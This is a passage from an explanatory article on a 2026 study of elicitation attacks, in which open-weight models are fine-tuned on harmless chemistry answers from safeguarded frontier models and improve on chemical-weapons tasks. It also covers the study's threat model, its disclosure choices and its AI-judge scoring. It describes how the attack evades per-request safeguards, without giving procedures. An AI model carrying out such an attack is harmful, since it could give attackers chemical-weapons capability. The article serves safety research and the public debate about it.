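# Anthropic's 2026 study of harmless chemistry data and chemical weapons capability in open AI models

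## What the researchers published and the idea behind it

In January 2026, six researchers reported that open AI models, which anyone can download, became better at tasks related to chemical weapons after extra training on harmless-looking chemistry answers. The answers came from more capable commercial models, whose safeguards did not block them because no single answer was dangerous. The researchers call the technique an elicitation attack. In their tests, it closed roughly 40 percent of the gap in ability between the open models and an unrestricted version of a stronger model.

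### The publication record

Kaunismaa, Griffin, Hughes and colleagues posted *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* on the preprint server arXiv on 20 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced it on 26 January. The first author, Jackson Kaunismaa, was a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. Avery Griffin, John Hughes, Mrinank Sharma and Erik Jones worked at Anthropic, and Christina Knight worked at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Kaunismaa and colleagues also presented the paper as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

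Four of the six authors worked for Anthropic, which had a stake in the result because it sells access to closed models. A finding that makes freely downloadable models look riskier does not hurt its business. But the same finding also exposes a weakness in the safeguards of closed models, including Anthropic's own, which does not make the company look good.

### Basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer usually keeps it on its own servers and gives customers access through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers) anyone can download, run and change. Kaunismaa and colleagues call such models "open-source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for models whose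 developers also release other essential components, such as source code and training data, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. "Open-weight" is more exact here because an elicitation attack requires only the weights.

For misuse, the difference between the two kinds of model is how much control the developer keeps after release. The provider of a frontier model can monitor requests, block answers, close accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over copies that other people have already downloaded.

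Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts so that it drafts them better, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one; Bengio and colleagues describe a "student" that learns by imitating a "teacher". It is a normal practice that companies routinely use to turn large models into small, cheap ones.

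An elicitation attack is an unusual form of distillation in which the teacher model never demonstrates the task the student model is meant to improve at. The teacher answers questions in neighbouring fields instead, and the attacker hopes that the improvement will carry over. In AI testing, "elicitation" usually means getting a model to show an ability that it already has but does not display by default, whereas "distillation" suggests that the teacher passes something to the student. The researchers use both words, but their summary, that the attack exploits "strong models' scientific knowledge and weak models' non-refusal", is closer to the idea of transfer.

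Developers of frontier models rely on two main protections against misuse. One is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and the other is classifiers, separate AI systems that label requests or answers so that the provider can block the dangerous ones. Both are output-level safeguards, meaning they work on individual requests and answers. The familiar way to defeat them is jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to get past the safeguards and make the model produce harmful content. In an elicitation attack, the attacker asks the frontier model only for harmless content, so no single exchange contains anything for a safeguard to catch.

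Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person or a model gains from an AI system, compared with going without it. Much of the literature measures uplift in people. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares participants who attempt a task using an AI system with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a narrower measure, the improvement in a model's written answers. Nobody in their study came any closer to possessing a weapon, so readers who take "uplift" in its everyday sense will overestimate what the paper's numbers show.

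### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they can get hold of, and which defences stand in their way. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues sort AI models by willingness and capability. "Willingness" here means whether a model answers a harmful request or refuses it, and implies nothing about motives.

Open-weight models can readily be made to comply with dangerous requests, but they are weak at fulfilling them. Many of their developers do train them to refuse, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that training and run the model on their own machine, without a provider's filter. According to the researchers, these models typically lacked the scientific knowledge to produce a coherent procedure for a chemical weapon. Safeguarded frontier models know far more chemistry, but an attacker has to jailbreak them to get at the dangerous part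 of it.

An attacker wants a capable model that will comply with harmful requests, which neither open-weight developers nor frontier providers offer. The elicitation attack is an attempt to build one. The abstract describes three stages. The attacker writes prompts in domains adjacent to the harmful task that do not request dangerous information, collects a safeguarded frontier model's responses to them, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on the resulting pairs.

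On the slides, the resulting model is rated "strong" on capability. That is generous, since most of the gap remained, and the researchers concede in the paper's conclusion that elicitation attacks do not currently match frontier models. They are more concerned about what could happen as frontier models improve. If a frontier model far exceeds the level of capability at which an AI system becomes dangerous, they argue, an attacker might be able to use it to raise an open-weight model above that level too, even if the open-weight model remains much less capable than the frontier model.

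Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open-weight model scores 20 on some test, a frontier model scores 70, and serious danger begins at 50. Closing 40 percent of the gap raises the open-weight model to 40, which is below the danger line. If the frontier model improves to 100 and the open-weight model still starts at 20, closing 40 percent of the gap raises it to 52, which is above the line, even though the attacker has learned nothing new and the open-weight developer has released nothing new. This assumes that the attack keeps closing the same share of the gap as the gap widens, which is an empirical question. But the example shows why closing only 40 percent of the gap could still be a concern.

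"Weak" in this scheme is relative to the frontier, and the gap is a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

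In general ability, the best open-weight model of December 2026 has therefore already passed every model that was publicly available when the paper appeared. The comparison is loose, because neither index measures chemistry, let alone chemical weapons. Still, it complicates the threat model by giving a reason to think the attack matters less. If open-weight models match today's frontier models within a few months, an elicitation attack mainly gives attackers some of that ability sooner. How much those months matter depends on how dangerous frontier models have become by then, and on whether developers of open-weight models keep releasing models with all their capabilities intact.

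### Risk from models in combination

Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the attack illustrates ecosystem-level risk, a danger that arises from several models being available together, even if each looks safe alone. The frontier provider sees chemistry questions like those students and industrial chemists ask every day. The open-weight developer tests its model before release and finds that it is poor at the dangerous task. Both companies can do their checks honestly and pass. The attacker creates the more capable model later, on a private computer that neither company monitors.

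This complicates the usual division of responsibility, in which each developer answers for its own product. The frontier provider can fairly say that it never gave a dangerous answer, and the open-weight developer can say that someone else altered its model after release. On their slides, the researchers judge that threats from combining models seem "underaddressed", which is fair if only tests of one model at a time count.

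Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had already argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models individually for misuse is inadequate. Erik Jones co-wrote both papers. The main difference is that in an elicitation attack the attacker no longer needs the frontier model once training ends, so a provider that becomes suspicious and closes the account then is too late to stop the attack.

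Almost any source of knowledge can be part of some dangerous combination, and nobody proposes to hold the publisher of a chemistry textbook responsible for what a reader does with it. The ecosystem idea can therefore guide decisions only when there is evidence that a particular combination adds something that its parts, and the ordinary alternatives to them, do not. Kaunismaa and colleagues set out to provide that evidence for one domain. In their slides, they leave open whether the same would happen in fields that depend more on factual knowledge, such as biology.

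### The decision to publish

Describing how a safeguard fails also shows people, to some degree, how to defeat it, and Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that releasing the work poses risks. They told model developers about the results before making them public, though they do not say there which developers they told or how much notice they gave. They withheld the exact test tasks, the scoring rubrics and several example prompts, but published much of the experimental set-up so that other researchers could replicate the study.

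The researchers' main argument is that silence would amount to "security through obscurity", a critical term among security engineers for a system that is safe only as long as attackers do not know how it works. They cite Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who set out in 1975 the principle that a protection mechanism should not depend on the secrecy of its design. The reasoning is that attackers find flaws by themselves, and secrecy mostly keeps those flaws from the people who might repair them.

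This argument has some merit here. The attack is a short step from distillation, which thousands of engineers practise, so someone with bad intentions would probably take that step unaided at some point. The researchers also report on their slides that the attack improves as frontier models improve, with no innovation by the attacker. If they are right, the risk would have grown even if they had kept quiet. The people who would have to respond work at frontier companies, at open-weight developers in several countries, and in governments, and a private warning would miss any developer that the researchers didn't think to contact or that started up later.

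The objection is that attackers can read the research too. Even with the most dangerous details removed, a published result shows them that an approach works, which spares them the effort and discouragement of trying things that fail. AI Frontiers, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, refers to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. A group that teaches jailbreaking may still lack the skill to fine-tune a model, but it would be complacent to assume that only well-meaning people read research on AI misuse.

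The researchers answer partly by citing precedent. Others have published jailbreaks that gave attackers a short-term advantage, and the field has generally accepted that tradeoff. The comparison is somewhat weaker than they suggest. The advantage from jailbreaking a closed model is short-term because the provider can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the repaired version. The researchers say that elicitation attacks require a new set of safeguards distributed among many developers, and that none of the strategies they suggest is perfect. Nobody can patch an open-weight model that is already on an attacker's hard drive. The old argument against security through obscurity is that a designer should not rely on secrecy. It does not follow that whoever finds a flaw should describe it before a repair exists, and security researchers often wait until one does.

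On balance, there seems to be a strong case for publishing the finding, but a weaker one for publishing enough of the method to repeat it. Developers and governments cannot plan for a risk they have not heard of. Far fewer of them need to reproduce the experiment, and those who do could ask for the details privately. But outsiders have good reason to distrust an AI company's safety claim when nobody else can check it, and the usual remedy is open replication. The researchers compromised by releasing the set-up and holding back the tasks and rubrics. That is defensible, though nobody has measured whether it helped defenders more than attackers.

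Kaunismaa's team included four Anthropic employees, so it had at least one channel for reporting the flaw that an independent researcher would not have had. AI Frontiers argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks they discover, and proposes that the industry borrow the disclosure norms of cybersecurity.

Anthropic was more guarded later that year. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

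The January paper looks remarkably open by comparison. But the cryptographers could point to existing standards that do not share the weaknesses. An organisation can switch to those without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so secrecy does defenders little harm. Kaunismaa and colleagues had no such replacement to offer, and anyone designing one has to understand, at least in outline, how the attack works.

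## How the study scored dangerous answers without carrying them out

Chemists usually find out whether a procedure works by following it in a laboratory. Doing that for chemical weapons would be illegal and extremely dangerous, so Kaunismaa and colleagues had to score the written answers instead, mostly with the help of an AI judge. Every figure in the study, including the headline 40 percent, depends on how well those scores reflect whether the procedures would work in a laboratory.

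Attackers also have difficulty checking answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report on an earlier defence against jailbreaks, notes that a malicious user could check an answer only by trying its instructions, which is much harder and slower than submitting it to an automatic grader.

Reading a procedure is a poor substitute for trying it, even when the reader is an expert and the chemistry is harmless. The journal Organic Syntheses prints a procedure only after a member of its editorial board has repeated it in their own laboratory. According to Bergman and Danheiser (2016), in *Reproducibility in Chemical Research*, the journal rejected 7.5 percent of the articles submitted between 2010 and 2016 because the editors could not come close enough to the reported yield or selectivity (how far a reaction favours the wanted product). The chemists who submitted these articles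 had written exceptionally detailed instructions, knew that someone would check them, and were on hand to help with problems. They had also presumably got the results they reported, whereas a procedure that an AI model has just composed has never been tried. Bergman and Danheiser add that complete failures are rare, so many of the rejected procedures probably worked to some degree.

### The eight tasks

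The six researchers reused eight tasks from work on classifiers published in 2025 by one of them, Mrinank Sharma, and other Anthropic researchers. Each task asks for instructions for making or processing a chemical weapon. Together they cover synthesis, purification, scaling up production, weaponization and safety precautions.

Anthropic had built a safeguard to block these tasks, so reusing them let the researchers test the attack against that safeguard. It also kept them from picking tasks on which the attack happened to do well. Another reason they give for choosing chemical weapons is that a correct answer takes a lot of skill, since "one small mistake can compromise the entire procedure". A good scoring method for these tasks therefore has to detect small mistakes.

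### Counting keywords

Sharma's team had scored answers with a rubric, in this case a checklist of technical terms. To build it, the team generated many good answers to each task with a version of Claude that does not refuse, then picked out specific details that kept recurring, such as temperatures, pressures and ingredients. An answer's score was the number of these terms it contained.

Suppose the same method produced a rubric for baked custard with six terms: egg yolks, cream, sugar, vanilla, water bath and 150 °C. One answer tells the cook to boil the egg yolks in the cream, stir in the sugar and vanilla, and bake the mixture in a water bath at 150 °C. It gets full marks because it contains all six terms, but boiling the yolks scrambles them. An experienced cook's answer says to pour warm cream slowly over the egg yolks, sugar and vanilla, then stand the dishes in a tin of hot water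 in a low oven until the custard barely wobbles. This recipe works, but it scores four out of six because it never says "water bath" and gives no temperature.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own material, where some procedures that scored highly on the rubric contained basic logical errors, such as steps in a physically implausible order. The rubric also doesn't weight errors by how serious they are. A custard recipe would lose a point for giving 160 °C instead of 150 °C, a trivial difference, but would lose none for boiling the yolks, which ruins the custard.

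On their slides, the researchers describe the rubric as a count of "correct keywords", but "correct" here means only that a strong model often used the keyword. Anthropic's public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025 relied on a similar idea. Claude graded each submission by comparing it with an answer from a model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed only 0.26 percent of its decisions. This suggests that the grader ran reliably, but it doesn't show whether the shared details were correct.

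A more careful checklist might have done better. *RubricBench* (2026), which studied rubrics that AI models write for general tasks, found that even human graders struggled when they had to follow a poor rubric, and that the quality of the rubric mattered more than the reasoning of whoever applied it. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead replaced the checklist altogether.

### Comparing answers with references

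The researchers' new method, anchored comparison, uses an AI judge to compare each answer with fixed reference answers, called "anchors". The researchers generated several anchors for each task with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after bypassing the models' safeguards. A language model then read several anchors and identified three or four broad subgoals that they all shared. For a custard recipe, for example, these might be preparing the mixture, baking it and cooling it.

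The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also with its safeguards bypassed. For each subgoal, it scored the tested answer and an anchor on the accuracy of technical details, the level of detail, and whether the steps fit together. The researchers averaged the difference between the two scores over all subgoals and anchors. The final score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the tested answer was as good as the anchors.

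A judge that knows something about cooking can object to boiled yolks even though nobody had listed them as a mistake, and can penalize them more than a slightly hot oven. It can also give credit for a tin of hot water. This flexibility is the main advantage over the rubric, but it depends entirely on how much the judge knows.

The anchors may contain errors. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because an anchor only has to be a consistent point of reference. This seems mostly right, since a bad anchor raises all the scores together if the judge compares every answer with the same anchors. But if the judge fails to recognise an error, it may give higher scores to answers that repeat it, and a model that has learned from Claude's answers is more likely than others to share Claude's mistakes. Adding anchors from a second company's model reduces this problem but does not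 remove it.

Research on grading in other fields suggests that comparison was a sensible choice. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys ranked answers almost perfectly when they compared them in pairs, but barely ranked them correctly when they scored them with a rubric. An AI grader also matched the attorneys' ranking better when it compared pairs. But the review warns that AI judges are biased by the length of answers and the order in which they see them, and notes that anchored comparisons with a reason for each criterion remain untested in legal grading.

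### Three tests of the scoring

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their scoring in three ways. The first test used chemical weapons experts from Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human evaluators. The experts read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, and from a version of Llama that had gone through the elicitation attack. For each pair, they rated on an eight-point scale which answer was more likely to help an adversary succeed.

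The anchored comparison matched the experts' choice of answer in 88 percent of the 120 pairs, and the rubric matched it in 75 percent. Always choosing the longer answer matched it in 72 percent. The rubric therefore did better than length alone by only about four pairs, which could easily be chance. The anchored comparison did better than length by about 19 pairs.

Still, 88 percent may overstate how well the AI judge compares answers of similar quality. The three models differed considerably in ability, so some pairs were probably easy to judge. The experts also read the procedures without testing them, so the figure measures agreement with expert opinion. After rating the answers, they reviewed the AI judge's written comparisons and gave 72 percent of them at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, though a fluent explanation can persuade a reader of a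 wrong conclusion.

For the next test, the researchers took good answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plant realistic mistakes in them, such as changed conditions or rearranged steps. An ideal scoring method would lower the score for every mistake. The anchored comparison did so for 50.9 percent of them and the rubric for 10.5 percent.

The judge is much better than the rubric, but it still misses half of the serious mistakes, which is a serious weakness in a subject where one mistake can ruin the result. This weakness is not unusual for an AI judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single faults in the work of AI research agents and asked other models to score the original and damaged versions. A judge passed only if it scored the original higher. The best judges passed 45.7 percent of the time for faults in reasoning, 54.5 percent for faults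 in tool use, and 47.5 percent for faults in the final report.

Wang and colleagues also provide some support for scoring answers part by part. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model than the one in the chemistry study, judged an agent's steps separately instead of as a whole, its success at detecting faults in the process rose from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. But some faults depended on context and were easier to see in the complete work. A chemical procedure can also fail this way, when each step looks reasonable but an earlier one makes a later one impossible.

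The last test came closest to checking the scores against laboratory results. The researchers took harmless procedures from Organic Syntheses that the journal's editors had already repeated. They had a frontier model write a task for each procedure so that the ideal answer would reproduce the published article. They then generated anchors and rubrics for these tasks and scored the articles alongside answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

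| | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) | Share of rubric keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | 4.6 | about 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 | about 40% |

The anchored comparison correctly ranked the published procedures first, but the rubric ranked them level with Llama's answers and far below Claude's. This is probably because the rubric's keywords came from AI-written answers, so another AI model tends to use more of them than a human chemist does, whether or not its procedure works. This is a particular problem for a study of distillation, because a model trained on Claude's answers may pick up Claude's vocabulary faster than its competence. The fine-tuned models' gains were indeed larger on the rubric.

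This test favours the anchored comparison quite strongly, but Gemini may have been trained on some of these procedures, since Organic Syntheses has an online edition. If so, it might have recognised a published procedure as correct without being able to judge an unfamiliar one. The researchers could not repeat the test on the weapons tasks because they had no laboratory-checked answers for them.

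### From scores to a percentage

A score such as 1.8 out of 8 means little by itself, so the researchers report most results as performance gap recovered. This is the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that fine-tuning covers:

Performance gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the weak model's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the strong model's score. In an invented example, the weak model scores 1.0, the strong model scores 3.0, and fine-tuning raises the weak model to 1.8. The gap (S − W) is 2.0 points and the gain (F − W) is 0.8 points, so the weak model has recovered 0.8 / 2.0, or 40 percent, of the gap. The researchers calculate this percentage for each task and then average it over the eight tasks. They can use scores from either the rubric or the anchored comparison, and the two can give different percentages for the same models.

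Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they asked how much a strong model could learn from a weaker one. They set the top of the scale by training the same strong model on correct answers. In the chemistry study, the strong model is the teacher, and the top of the scale is usually the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different model from the one the researchers fine-tuned.

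The result can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent. If fine-tuning makes the model worse, F is lower than W and the result is negative. In the example, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives −10 percent. Some of the study's control runs, in which the training material did not come from a frontier model, had negative results.

A result above 100 percent means that the fine-tuned model scored higher than the strong model that defines S. This can happen when the training answers come from a newer model than that one. Kaunismaa and colleagues report about 180 percent on one task, where they fine-tuned Llama on answers from Claude 4 Opus but still used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define S. This does not mean that Llama had overtaken Claude 4 Opus. With the invented scores above, 180 percent would correspond to F = 4.6.

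The percentage can also mislead when the gap between the weak and strong models is small. If the weak model scores 1.0 and the strong one 1.2, a gain of 0.3 points counts as 150 percent. If the weak model starts out ahead, the denominator is negative and an improvement shows up as a loss. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in that case. A single extreme task can also greatly change the average of eight tasks. If seven tasks stood at 30 percent and one at 180 percent, the average would be about 49 percent.

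The formula compares the sizes of differences between scores, so it also works only if a rise from 1.0 to 1.8 represents about as much improvement as a rise from 2.2 to 3.0. The comparison with experts shows that the anchored scores usually put two answers in the right order, but not that the points are evenly spaced. "Closed some of the gap" is therefore a safer conclusion than "closed 40 percent of it", and small differences between percentages deserve little weight.

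### Keeping length out of the result

Fine-tuning can change the length of a model's answers as well as their quality. Longer answers could score higher on both methods without being better, because they have more chances to include keywords and the AI judge tends to rate them as more detailed.

Other research has found the same tendency of AI judges to favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in several languages, human readers rated some pairs of answers as equally good. When a judge picked a winner from one of those pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of useful content by padding some answers with filler and cutting useful material out of others. All five judges in the study could recognise a more complete answer. One of them, a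 Claude model, marked padded answers down slightly, so the bias differs from one judge to another.

The expert test gives a more direct reason for concern, because length alone predicted the experts' choices 72 percent of the time. In all but one of their experiments, Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore steered all the models towards answers of similar length and excluded those that were still much too long or too short. This makes verbosity an unlikely explanation for the main results, though answers of the same length can still differ in how much confident detail they contain.

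### Errors that averaging does not remove

The researchers acknowledge that the AI judge can hallucinate, stating false chemistry as fact and adjusting a score accordingly. The models that wrote the anchors can also hallucinate. To limit the effect of these errors, the researchers ran the judge several times and averaged the results over these runs and over several anchors. Averaging works well against random errors but much less well against errors that the judge repeats in every run.

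More recent models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. In *ChemTriage*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review plans for harmless chemical syntheses and decide whether each could go ahead with the materials and equipment on record, needed more information, or should stop. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the three kinds of case, was 59.4 percent, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing. A more structured procedure, which tied each requirement to the record that supported it, raised this to 70.8 percent. Models checking single quantities on their own were 93.8 to 98.4 percent accurate, so the remaining difficulty lay mostly in judging the plan as a whole. Reviewing a plan against laboratory records differs from comparing two written answers, but these results are a reason not to assume that a newer judge would solve the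 problem.

The judge may miss more mistakes in some models' answers than in others. Llama's original answers were weak, and many of their errors were probably obvious. If fine-tuning replaced some of those with errors that are harder to spot, the score would rise more than the answers improved, and the attack would look more effective than it was. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not measure this bias, which could be small.

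Averaging over subgoals can also hide a fatal mistake. If an answer equals the anchors on three of four subgoals but falls four points short on the last because of such a mistake, its average is only one point below theirs, even though following it would produce nothing. The researchers chose chemistry because a single error can ruin the result, but their scoring gives partial credit. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a model knows about a task, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model's instructions would work.

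The study also used only eight tasks. They cover several stages of the work, but other questions at the same stages might have given quite different averages. The experts checked the scoring on only four of the eight tasks. Running the judge repeatedly makes the score for each task more precise, but it doesn't make the set of tasks more representative.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that the score is relative. On the harmless tasks, procedures that had worked in a laboratory averaged 4.6, only slightly above parity with anchors that no chemist had tried. On the weapons tasks, nobody knows what a working procedure would score or whether any of the anchors would work. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions were useless, an open-weight model could close the entire gap to it and still produce useless instructions.

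## How much the open models improved, and why

Kaunismaa and colleagues ran their main experiment on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 2 27B from Google, and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then measured how much of the performance gap between the two models had closed on the eight chemical weapons tasks.

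All four models improved. On the anchored comparison, where an AI judge compares each answer with fixed references, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8 percent of the gap, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7 percent, and the other two fell in between. On the rubric, which counts technical keywords, the results ranged from 34.2 percent for Gemma 2 27B to 61.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The "approximately 40%" in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the model that improved most, on the more demanding of the two measures.

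These percentages do not show which model gained the most ability, because each is a share of that model's own gap with Claude. If Claude scored 3.0 on the judge's scale, for example, a small model that started at 0.5 would gain 0.62 points by recovering 24.7 percent of its gap, while a larger one that started at 1.5 would gain only 0.58 points by recovering 38.8 percent.

The error bars on the main results show one standard error, a measure of how far an average typically varies by chance. In comparable runs with Llama 3.3 70B, the standard errors were between 3.4 and 4.9 percentage points. If those in the main experiment were similar, chance can't explain a gain of 38.8 percent, and the difference between 38.8 and 24.7 percent is probably real too. A difference of three or four points between two models would mean little. The error bars also don't account for any bias in the judge, which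 could shift all the results in the same direction.

### Why the keyword count shows larger gains

Llama 3.3 70B's gain on the rubric was more than 50% larger than its gain on the anchored comparison, partly because the rubric is biased towards Claude's own vocabulary.

Rubric scores can also overstate the improvement because an extra keyword can only raise them. Take a rubric with 20 keywords, of which the original Llama uses 8, Claude uses 16 and the fine-tuned Llama uses 13. Llama has gained 5 of the 8 keywords that separated it from Claude, or 62.5 percent. If three of those five keywords appear in steps that would ruin the result, the rubric still shows 62.5 percent. A judge that notices the errors gives no credit for those steps and may mark the answer down. This makes the anchored comparison the better guide. Its judge also misses many mistakes, though, so even 38.8 percent may be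 too high.

Which model gained least also depends on the measure. It was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, on the anchored comparison and Gemma 2 27B on the rubric. One of the two largest models gained most on the anchored comparison, but four models from three companies are too few to establish that larger models benefit more, particularly as they differ in much more than size.

### What the two controls rule out

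Almost any extra training on chemistry might improve a model's answers to chemistry questions, so Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two controls, each with roughly as much training material as the attack. Both gave small or negative results. According to their conference slides, only the elicitation attack consistently improved all four models on both measures.

In one control, the researchers trained each open model on chemistry questions and answers it had written itself. If the attack worked only by giving the model practice at answering chemistry questions, this training should have worked as well. It did not, so the frontier model must have contributed something. The control doesn't show exactly what, because both the questions and the answers changed.

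Self-training is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on its own correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 64.0 to 74.7 percent on the training problems, but only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent on new ones. That model had the advantage of training only on answers known to be correct, whereas nobody could check the open models' chemistry in the same way.

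The other control used open chemistry textbooks, from high school to undergraduate level, to test whether public information would work as well as a frontier model's answers. The training format also differed, since the model learned to answer questions in the attack but to predict the next word of running text in this control. A model might learn some chemistry from a textbook without getting better at answering questions. It might even get worse, because training on continuous prose can weaken the habit of giving direct, complete answers, which would explain a negative result.

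The textbook control shows only that these textbooks, in this format, did not produce the improvement that Claude's answers did. Introductory textbooks are a small part of what is public, so other public information might still substitute for a frontier model. The researchers also briefly tested the textbook material rewritten as questions and answers, but they left that version out of their main comparison.

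### Answers from stronger models

Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the attack with answers from successive Anthropic and OpenAI models, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B as the student. The fine-tuned model scored higher with each new release in either family. Llama closed 71.1 percent of the gap when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus, compared with 38.8 percent in the main experiment.

The 71.1 percent figure still measures Llama's progress toward the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its teacher was Claude 4 Opus. Its progress toward Claude 4 Opus was smaller. For example, if the original Llama scored 1.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.0 and Claude 4 Opus 4.0, recovering 71.1 percent of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise Llama to about 2.4, which is only 47 percent of the way to Claude 4 Opus.

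One task, on which Llama reached about 180 percent, also raises the average considerably. The other seven must have averaged only about 56 percent. The researchers write that Llama came to "nearly match" Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sometimes exceeded it. It would be more accurate to say that Llama exceeded Sonnet on some tasks and stayed well behind on others.

Llama's gain grew by a factor of about 1.8 when the teacher changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, because the researchers' concern about the future depends on whether the attack keeps improving as frontier models pull further ahead. Llama closed the same share of the gap to its teacher if Claude 4 Opus was about 1.8 times as far ahead of Llama as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, and a smaller share if the lead was larger. Llama's own score rose in either case.

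This trend may not hold more widely, because stronger models are not always better teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairings of teacher and student on reasoning problems and found that neither the teacher's size nor its own performance reliably predicted how much the student improved. Some very large models were often worse teachers than a much smaller one. The chemistry study compared successive models within two families, where a steady trend is probably more likely than across many developers. A small open model may also stop benefiting from better teachers at some point, though Llama 3.3 70B had not obviously reached that point.

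More training data also helped. On some tasks the model kept improving as the researchers added data, while on others its performance levelled off early.

### Polish or chemistry

Llama's answers might have scored higher because they had come to sound like Claude's, a concern also raised by earlier work on imitating ChatGPT. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built similar imitators and had crowd workers compare their answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, models trained on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations did no better than before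 the training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and readers without expert knowledge missed the errors.

The chemistry study could have had the same problem, since its scores also depend on a human or automated grader reading the answers. The researchers had already made the answers similar in length, but answers of similar length can still differ in polish. They therefore trained Llama on Claude's answers from several other fields, some closer to the target tasks than others. These answers resembled the chemistry answers in length and formatting. If polish alone explained the improvement, training on any of these fields should have helped about as much, but answers from more distant fields helped much less.

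This is a good reply to the claim that polish explains all of the improvement, but polish could still explain some of it, because even training on the distant fields produced some gain. The researchers call the benefit of training on other domains "minimal" in the paper, but on their slides they say only that such training helps "somewhat less". Some of the improvement may well come from general habits, such as giving specific details or working through a task in order, that a model can learn from good answers on any technical subject.

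A narrower version of the objection also remains. Chemistry procedures are written in a particular style, with quantities, conditions and warnings in expected places. A model could learn this style from harmless chemistry without getting better at choosing steps that work, but it would not learn the style from answers about an unrelated subject. Comparing training on different fields cannot separate knowledge of chemistry from skill at writing like a chemist. The best evidence against this version is that the judge usually agreed with human experts, who should be harder to impress than crowd workers. But their overall agreement with the judge doesn't show how often they preferred the fine-tuned Llama to the original.

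The 2023 study gives some reason to think that the improvement was more than style. Broad imitation failed in that study, but when Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question, its accuracy on that type improved greatly and quickly approached ChatGPT's. The elicitation attack lies between these cases, because its training material comes from a limited area but the researchers tested the model on tasks outside that area.

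### Elicited or newly learned

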